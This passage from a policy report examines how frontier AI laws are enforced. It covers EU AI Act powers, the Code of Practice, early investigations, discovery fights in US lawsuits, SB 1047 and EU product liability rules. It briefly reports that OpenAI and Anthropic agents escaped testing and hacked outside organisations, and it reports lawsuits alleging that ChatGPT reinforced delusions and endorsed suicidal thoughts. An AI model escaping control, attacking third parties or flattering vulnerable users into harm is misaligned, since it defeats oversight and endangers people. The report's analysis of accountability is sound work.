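2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
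3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if those documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
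5. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that broke the act intentionally or negligently.

A provider that ignores a request for documents, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for breaking a safety duty. A developer that withholds records proving a breach would therefore risk a second fine as large as the first in the EU, whereas in California it loses little by resisting the state's efforts to obtain them.

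The Commission can also impose the fine itself, whereas California's Attorney General has to win in court first. The provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court may increase it instead.

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This protects companies from orders based on rumour. It also means that officials must be able to run a convincing test before they can require better safeguards, even though eliciting a model's best performance is difficult.

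The act also does not let officials enter a company's premises to investigate a model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including products that a company builds on its own model. Officials might therefore be able to enter an office to investigate a chatbot but not the model behind it. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, reports more broadly that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations.

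Procedural rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how a provider must give access to its model, how the Commission selects experts, and how it opens and closes a case. A company facing a fine can see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. The rules also set time limits on bringing a case and protect confidential information.

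Officials still need a reason to inspect a provider, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two channels that could supply one. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This channel is open to people whom the special protections in California's SB 53 leave out, such as the engineer who runs the computing cluster. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission about its provider. They may notice problems early because they use the model every day, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

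### What the Code of Practice adds

The act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Signing is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

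Under the code's safety and security chapter, a provider writes a framework that covers at least weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines *risk tiers*, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that further gains in ability can trigger stronger safeguards.

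The developer still chooses where the tiers lie, as in California, but the AI Office gets a much fuller explanation than California's officials do. A signatory must send the office a *Model Report*, normally by the day of release. The report must describe the tests and safeguards, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and identify which changes would undermine that conclusion. It gives the regulator specific claims to check, but outsiders have less to criticise because the public may see only a summary.

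The code also requires a developer to have independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks. The developer can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

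The second exception could excuse many developers, because few organisations can do this work. The fee a developer offers and the limits it puts on publication also affect whether anyone qualified applies. The AI Office has begun to address the shortage with a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

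The code's incident rules are much broader than those of the US states. A signatory must send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as theft of the model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

Signing the code of practice helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but does not create a presumption that it does. The act gives that presumption only to companies that follow formal European technical standards. The Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. A company that has not signed must explain how else it meets the law, and can expect more requests for information and access. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In return, a signatory gives officials written promises and reports that they can later compare with its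 records.

### The first four months of enforcement

Providers had these duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. Cooperation from companies mattered too. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before the public learned of them.

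The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen said the office had also sent guidance on how external evaluation should work. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in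 close dialogue with them.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the AI Act, a company does not have to answer a simple request, as Mondaq explains. Article 91 has no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so the recipients very probably had to reply.

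In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing the same report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

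The Commission asked for more details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. By early December the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

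A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that companies had already had to hand over information, but he would not describe it, so outsiders cannot yet tell how good it is.

### Does the act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused harm during tests, and the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower reading, saying that the rules do not apply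 during testing but start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

The act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the *development* of a systemic-risk model, as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 can require notice before training is complete, which suggests that the act has some bearing on unreleased models. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this argument is weaker than it sounds because the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to get out.

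The companies can argue that an exclusion for testing means little if it disappears whenever a test goes wrong. This argument is strongest for a model that never left the company, and much weaker for one that was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test, because its provider then had continuing duties. But a model that never left the company may also be its most dangerous, and a compute threshold cannot help if the act does not yet apply to a model that exceeds it. An amendment that clearly covered internal use would be safer than relying on a court to accept the Commission's reading.

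### Is a low line tolerable if developers can contest it?

A threshold of 10^25 operations is low by current standards. By the earlier calculation, a training run of that size costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. One defence of a low threshold is that it does limited damage when harmless models can be removed from the category and officials can inspect the rest.

The cut-off formula for a noisy test partly supports this defence. In the earlier example with the noisier test and a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off was 1.09, and the law missed 53% of hazardous models. If most harmless models can rebut the presumption quickly, reducing the average burden of covering one from 1 to 0.4, the best cut-off falls to 0.17 and the law misses only 20% of hazardous models.

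But this assumes that the regulator never accepts a rebuttal for a hazardous model. Suppose it wrongly does so for 30% of the hazardous models above the line. Covering these models is then worth less, so the best cut-off rises to 0.53. The law misses 32% of hazardous models because they score too low and another 20% because of mistaken rebuttals. The total of 52% is almost as high as it was without any right to rebut. The benefit of combining a low line with an easy rebuttal therefore depends on how well the regulator can spot a bad argument.

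Article 52 reduces that danger by making the exit hard, but developers of harmless models then save much less by using it. Alder may have to hire lawyers, forecast its model's abilities and prepare for all the duties while it waits for an answer. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a further $1 million on evaluations and paperwork would be a noticeable cost for a company that spent $14 million on its training run. The EU has no revenue threshold to exempt such a company.

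The regulator's capacity is the larger worry. Before the new powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. AFP reported in October that the whole office had about 125 staff, even though the Commission had announced 38 additional people in July, so the figures may not count the same jobs. A safety staff of 40 would mean about four people for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions. METR and Redwood needed six days on site to examine one incident at one company, with its cooperation.

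The projection cited earlier puts more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030. If that is right, the EU threshold will cover at least that many, and each of the 40 people would be responsible for at least five. Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks. The scientific panel helps, and the Commission can hire outside experts, but someone in the office still has to choose what to test and defend the result in court.

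More staff would not overcome every obstacle to access. AFP reports that US export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A fine for refusing access makes little sense if the company's own government has forbidden it to comply. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which may make the Commission more cautious about using its strongest powers. Help Net Security reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year, and that he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a large fine.

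The compute threshold is also becoming outdated, and rebuttals cannot fix this. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so each improvement at the frontier strengthens Alder's argument that its model should leave the category, even though the model has not become any safer. If it could help someone make a biological weapon in 2027, it could still do so in 2029, when it might look unremarkable beside its competitors. If the Commission raised the compute figure to 10^26, it would end the presumption for models like Alder's without checking whether they are dangerous. It would be sensible for the Commission to first test a sample of models between the old and new figures, using the access it already has the power to demand.

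## Lawsuits and compelled disclosure as enforcement

The European Commission has only enough staff to investigate a limited number of models. Private lawsuits add investigators whom the state does not have to pay, because anyone who is injured can sue the developer they hold responsible. In the United States the usual claim is negligence, which has no compute, revenue or capability threshold. A developer is liable if it failed to take *reasonable care*, meaning that it was less careful than a sensible company would have been in its position, and someone was harmed as a result. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model with 10^22 operations can therefore be negligent just as OpenAI can, even though SB 53 seems not to cover it.

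In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose an extra round of safety testing costs $200,000 and would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 20,000. The expected saving is $500,000, so a careful developer would run the tests. If the reduction were only 1 in 100,000, the expected saving would be $100,000, and skipping the tests would not be negligent. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, this test adjusts to each company's risk. But to apply it, a court must learn what the company knew about that risk, and most of that information is in the company's own files.

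A negligence suit normally begins after an injury, whereas an evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before release. But discovery can uncover evidence that no test of the model would, such as an email in which an executive decided to shorten the testing. The plaintiff's lawyers also gain from finding a problem, unlike an auditor who hopes for another contract. The public may see little of what they find, since judges often let companies file sensitive documents under seal.

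| Stage | What the plaintiff must do | Evidence that becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading | Allege facts that support a claim | Nothing from the developer; only the plaintiff's own records, published documents and press reports |
| Discovery | Show that each request is relevant and proportionate | Emails, test results, logs, training data and sworn testimony from staff |
| Expert evidence | Show that the expert is qualified and the method reliable | Independent analysis of the model and the records |
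| Summary judgment | Point to evidence that a jury could accept | Legal briefs that quote internal documents, often with redactions |
| Trial or settlement | Persuade a judge or jury, or agree terms | Public testimony and exhibits at trial; usually nothing new after a settlement |

### Pleading a claim without the developer's records

In a US federal court, a plaintiff's complaint must contain facts that make the claim plausible, and the plaintiff has to find those facts without the defendant's help. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday over its job-screening tools, relied largely on the pattern of his own rejections. Cen and colleagues report that he had made more than 100 applications and that one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge thought this made automated discrimination plausible and let the main claims proceed to discovery.

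Families suing over ChatGPT may start with more evidence, because they may have the conversations. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that San Francisco's Superior Court coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, that its design made it too eager to please, and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of the eight argue *negligence per se*, in which breaking a law counts as carelessness, and all four cite California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

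Judges still have to decide whether the law allows some of these claims. Product liability covers products but not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a service. In an earlier case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features. The court was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. National Law Review expects questions like these to reach the appeals courts before the end of the decade.

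On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a chatbot case against OpenAI continue without deciding who was at fault. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court, and OpenAI argued that the federal case should not run alongside the state one. Seeborg disagreed because a chatbot that encourages harm to others does not necessarily encourage self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

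OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If the court dismisses the cases, discovery will not reveal what OpenAI's own monitoring had detected about the gunman.

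Such disputes can last for years. Tawainna Anderson's ten-year-old daughter died in December 2021 after trying a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. A judge dismissed the mother's suit in 2022 under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. An appeals court revived it in August 2024, but discovery had not begun when Cen and colleagues reviewed the case.

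A victim of an engineered pathogen would find it harder to plead a case than any of these plaintiffs, because the victim would have no conversations to quote and might not know which company's model the attacker had used. Pleading is therefore probably hardest for the harms that frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent.

### How companies resist disclosure

Discovery in a federal case covers whatever is relevant to the claim, if the burden is proportionate. Cen and colleagues studied how companies and public agencies resist discovery in 13 cases or groups of related cases. The systems involved ranged from teacher-scoring software to ChatGPT. They began with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and used AI search tools, so their collection shows which arguments come up but not how often each succeeds.

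| Argument against access | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A general description is enough | A defendant in California wanted the source code of DNA software that the prosecution relied on | The appeals court refused |
| The developer's own studies are enough | In New Jersey, the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of the same software | The appeals court ordered access |
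| A person made the decision | UnitedHealth said its tool only guided decisions about care after hospital | The judge refused to limit the first stage of discovery to that question |
| The system is a trade secret | Houston's schools used secret software to score teachers | An expert saw part of the code but could not reproduce the scores |
| Users have a right to privacy | OpenAI resisted handing over ChatGPT conversations | The court ordered it to produce 20 million |
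| The work would cost too much | A Michigan agency put the cost of reviewing contractors' emails at $1.5 million | The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold them |
| Another kind of access would do | Workday offered training data instead of results for real applicants | The plaintiffs had still not received the applicants' results |
| The records no longer exist | Canada's immigration service deleted its visa spreadsheets daily | The court ruled that it did not need to produce them |

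Courts sometimes rely on a company's own description of its system to decide what it must disclose. The Workday plaintiffs asked for data from bias tests of a screening tool. Workday replied that the tool was an algorithm and not a model, so no evaluation data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. That decision may encourage other companies to test less.

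Even complete disclosure provides only evidence that already exists. When disabled people in Idaho challenged a tool that had cut their care budgets, they obtained its training data, its formula and the results for each person. They also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, but the state had never run any.

A lawsuit by a group of authors accusing Meta of training its Llama models on pirated books shows how much disclosure can depend on luck. A company witness testified that Meta could find no evidence of what it had downloaded, but Meta produced a former employee's download logs in April 2025. The authors learned of an internal database recording Meta's approvals only because another document linked to it. Meta did not search one store of files until September 2025, three months after the judge had ruled that the training was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying.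 Cen and colleagues suggest that the judge ruled on a materially incomplete record. That seems right, although the late documents mostly concerned how Meta got the books, and the ruling depended heavily on whether training had harmed the market for them.

These cases also illustrate the seven kinds of access that challengers may lack:

- *Model:* the right to query a system or examine its weights and activations. The version of the DNA software in the New Jersey case was newer than every study the state cited to support it.
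- *Data:* what the developer used for training, fine-tuning and testing. Meta called its mix of training data a competitive secret.
- *Documentation:* records of why a company designed the system as it did. Companies guard these closely because outsiders can hardly infer them.
- *Logs:* records of what the system did in use, such as ChatGPT conversations.
- *Expertise:* people who can frame a precise request and challenge a technical answer.
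- *Compute:* enough processing power to test the model at scale or retrain it.
- *Infrastructure:* the software and equipment for doing so. The New York Times had to search OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided.

The strongest evidence for a lawsuit sometimes comes from an official investigation. Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud ran from 2013 to 2015 without human review. The state's Auditor General later examined more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and found no actual fraud in 93% of them. No single claimant could have produced that figure, and an appeals court relied on it. A plaintiff suing an AI developer could use a regulator's findings in the same way, so lawsuits are likely to work better where someone also has inspection powers.

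### Twenty-four disputes over source code

TrueAllele, the DNA software in the California and New Jersey cases, estimates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. Its reliability has been at issue in more than 50 criminal proceedings. Defendants sought the source code in 24 of them, and Cen and colleagues found that courts denied the request in 21.

The legal test for scientific evidence seemed to make little difference to whether courts ordered disclosure. Under the *Frye* standard, which some states follow, courts consider whether experts in the field generally accept a method. Under *Daubert*, which other states and the federal courts follow, they also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs. Courts refused disclosure in 12 of the 13 *Frye* cases and three of the four *Daubert* cases, even though one might expect *Daubert* to favour it. Four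 cases are too few to prove that the standard is irrelevant.

All three successful requests were fairly recent, and the defence in each could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in similar software. In New Jersey, the similar software was a program called FST. After a federal court ordered the release of FST's code, reviewers discovered that it silently left out some of the DNA data, which its published method had not mentioned. That finding helped to justify disclosure in the New Jersey case.

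The figure of 21 out of 24 is a poor guide to how likely a court is to refuse access to a frontier model. All the cases concern one company's product, and judges often relied on earlier rulings that rested on that company's studies. The defendants also wanted code from a company that was not a party to their case, whereas someone suing OpenAI can demand records from OpenAI directly. Source code also matters less for a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

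### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. Other news organisations have since joined the litigation. It is one of the clearest examples of how far discovery against a frontier developer can reach and how slowly it moves.

OpenAI first let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data in a controlled environment. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, much of their work disappeared from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, which made the results unreliable. Each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses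 and for sequences of six words. Cen and colleagues point out that this could miss paraphrased or republished articles.

The newspapers also wanted to see the logs of what ChatGPT had told its users. In November 2024 they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving those logs, despite their requests. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all such logs that it would otherwise delete, and the general order lasted until September.

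By then, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the two sides were negotiating over a sample of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held. The newspapers asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The court decided that the other conversations were relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but thought the sample's size, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order protected them well enough.

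A sample like this can reveal a pattern but is unlikely to capture a single event. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduces part of an article, 20 million conversations should contain about 200 examples. But if OpenAI holds 30 billion conversations and only one of them helped an attacker, a random sample of 20 million has less than a 0.1% chance of including it. The victim of an attack would need an order to search a particular user's conversations, which raises greater privacy concerns and requires knowing which user to search for.

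Internal messages have revealed more than any test of ChatGPT could. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that the Times's brief for summary judgment quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. In another exchange, a researcher told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a way around the newspaper's paywall, and Brockman answered "ah nice". Plaintiffs in a safety lawsuit could look for similar messages about a skipped test or an ignored warning. However, the Times's lawyers chose the passages quoted here, and outsiders cannot easily check the context. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* reports that the underlying documents remain sealed or redacted at the companies' request.

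The parties are still fighting over discovery. On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversations and for hiding, over two years, that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They say an employee's sworn testimony contradicts what the company told them. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations.

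Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not ruled on fair use almost three years after the Times sued OpenAI. By July, the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity. Few injured families could afford a case on that scale, though lawyers may take one in return for a share of the damages.

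### Proving that the model made the difference

Even good documents do not prove what caused an injury. John Wihbey, a media professor at Northeastern University, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* that it is not easy to show how a particular technology harmed a particular person. He doubts that the chatbot cases will change the industry as the tobacco settlements did.

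Under reasoning that US courts have sometimes used for injuries from toxic chemicals, victims of an attack would have to show that an AI model more than doubled the attackers' chance of making a weapon. Suppose the attackers had a 5% chance with the model and would have had a 2% chance without it. If they succeed, the probability that they needed the model is (5 − 2)/5, or 60%, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If their chance without the model was 4%, the probability is only 20%, and the victims lose. Some courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which can be easier to prove.

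Either way, an expert would have to estimate how much the model helped, and the obvious evidence is the kind of capability evaluation developers run before release. The expert would also need access to the version of the model involved in the case. Many of the chatbot cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, the same month the San Francisco court coordinated the cases.

A plaintiff can also lose an expert through a procedural mistake. In one of the Michigan benefit cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers named an expert on automated systems as a rebuttal witness, who responds to the other side's experts. But the companies had presented their witnesses mainly as fact witnesses rather than experts, which left him little to rebut. He had not filed the full report required of an ordinary expert, so the court excluded him. Cen and colleagues note that few people can evaluate these systems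 independently, so a plaintiff who loses one expert may be unable to find another.

### A test for deciding who gets access

Cen and colleagues propose a test to make disputes over access more predictable:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the plaintiff can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the developer. The result must be at least as high as for the *baseline*, which is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the basic claim.
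3. The developer may offer a substitute if it would prove the same point and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. It may even let the jury assume the worst about evidence it wants to keep secret.

Suppose a hospital sues after an attacker used a model to shut down its network. The baseline disclosure might be the attacker's conversations and permission to query the same version of the model, with a benefit of $2 million and a risk of $500,000, which gives a benefit-to-risk ratio of 4. If the hospital also asks for the developer's internal hacking tests, the benefit might rise to $3 million and the risk to $600,000. This raises the ratio to 5, so the request passes.

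The second step is seriously flawed because Cen and colleagues define benefit as what the plaintiff would have to spend to get the same access independently. Suppose the hospital asks for the model's weights, which would cost $500 million to recreate, and there is a 5% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $2 billion. The risk is $100 million, so the ratio is again 5 and the request passes, even though the weights may add little to the hospital's case. Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail, but their definition can make an expensive model easier to obtain than a useful memo. The third step does not solve this, because a substitute with a ratio of 4 would be unacceptable.

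A judge could instead measure how much the evidence would improve the plaintiff's chance of proving the claim. Cen and colleagues avoid this because nobody can know that chance in advance, but judges already make such rough guesses when they decide whether a request is proportionate. Their test also relies on the developer for much of the information about risk, and it comes too late to help a plaintiff whose case ends at the pleading stage. Its most useful idea is that a developer that refuses a request should have to offer something equally informative.

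### Settlements and secret evidence

Cen and colleagues found that companies and agencies often settled when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws. Houston agreed to stop dismissing teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. Michigan paid $20 million to about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, the largest copyright settlement so far.

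A settlement can compensate victims and change what a company does, but it rarely makes the evidence public. The next plaintiff may have to fight for the same documents, and a regulator may never learn that they exist. A trial is more open but riskier. The plaintiffs who sued CoreLogic in 2018 over its tenant-screening software went through a ten-day trial without obtaining the program's matching logic. The trial judge awarded one of them damages on a narrow claim under credit-reporting law, but an appeals court reversed that award in 2026, leaving no judgment against the company.

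### SB 1047 and a duty of care to the public

A state attorney general usually has less reason than a private plaintiff to accept money and stay silent. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and let the Attorney General sue to enforce it.

Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a *critical harm*, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly outside audit, and the Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted audit report.

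A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. A developer could not have avoided liability by writing a vague protocol, as it can under SB 53, because a poor protocol would itself have been evidence of carelessness.

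If a developer broke the law and somebody was injured, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of training the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $139 million to train, a first violation could have led to a penalty of $13.9 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, or gone to court before any injury if there was an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that saved $2 million by ignoring a duty would have lost money on average if the chance of the violation being proved was above about 14%. Under SB 53, the penalty would not exceed that saving even if the violation was certain to be proved.

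Newsom's veto message of September 2024 mostly criticised the bill's scope. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

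Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 fit poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its heavier duties reach even fewer small developers, but it drops SB 1047's duty of care. Newsom's point about small models is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but not against a duty of reasonable care, which ordinary negligence law already imposes on developers of every size.

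### Using published safety documents as evidence

None of the three later state acts lets an injured person sue a developer for breaking its safety duties, though employees in California can sue over retaliation. The state decides whether to enforce those duties, so a developer that violates its safety framework may face no case if the Attorney General is busy or unconvinced.

Victims can still sue for negligence, and the acts give them better evidence to start with. In the earlier example, a developer promised 200 hours of testing and did 50. A former employee's account of the shortfall, or an Illinois audit report that recorded it, could help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss and would justify a precise request for the test records. The public cannot obtain the company's confidential filings with the state through a records request, but a court could still order the company to hand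 over its own copies if no other protection applied.

Breaking a safety promise does not automatically prove negligence. US courts often let juries consider a company's safety rules as evidence of what it thought prudent, without treating those rules as the legal standard. New York courts, however, exclude internal rules that demand more than reasonable care. A developer there could argue that the 200 hours it promised exceeded reasonable care and that 50 would have been enough.

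A plaintiff might also try negligence per se, as some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs have. California presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. Skipping a promised safeguard could injure someone, though failing to publish a document seldom does. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a court might well decide that a single suicide is not the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. The law's threshold of more than 50 casualties could then limit private negligence claims, even though negligence itself has no such threshold.

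### European rules that shift the burden of proof

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it riskier for a company to withhold evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The new directive also drops the previous one's exclusion of property damage below €500.

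Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if

- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
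- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Another presumption helps claimants for whom the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided they show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

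If a court asks a chatbot company for its records of a conversation that preceded a death and the company refuses, a family in the United States might spend a year fighting the refusal. Under the directive, the company would have to prove that its chatbot was not defective, which would be difficult without showing the records. The proposed presumption that a model is above the compute threshold if its developer cannot produce the required logs works in much the same way.

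The directive leaves considerable gaps in protection against catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A power company could not claim under it for the failure of its network. A developer can also normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and developers may be tempted to use this defence because evaluations are so unreliable. Courts have yet to decide whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models count as mandatory safety rules.

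A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company had broken its duty of care if it refused. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's own rules.

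### A shield from liability in Illinois

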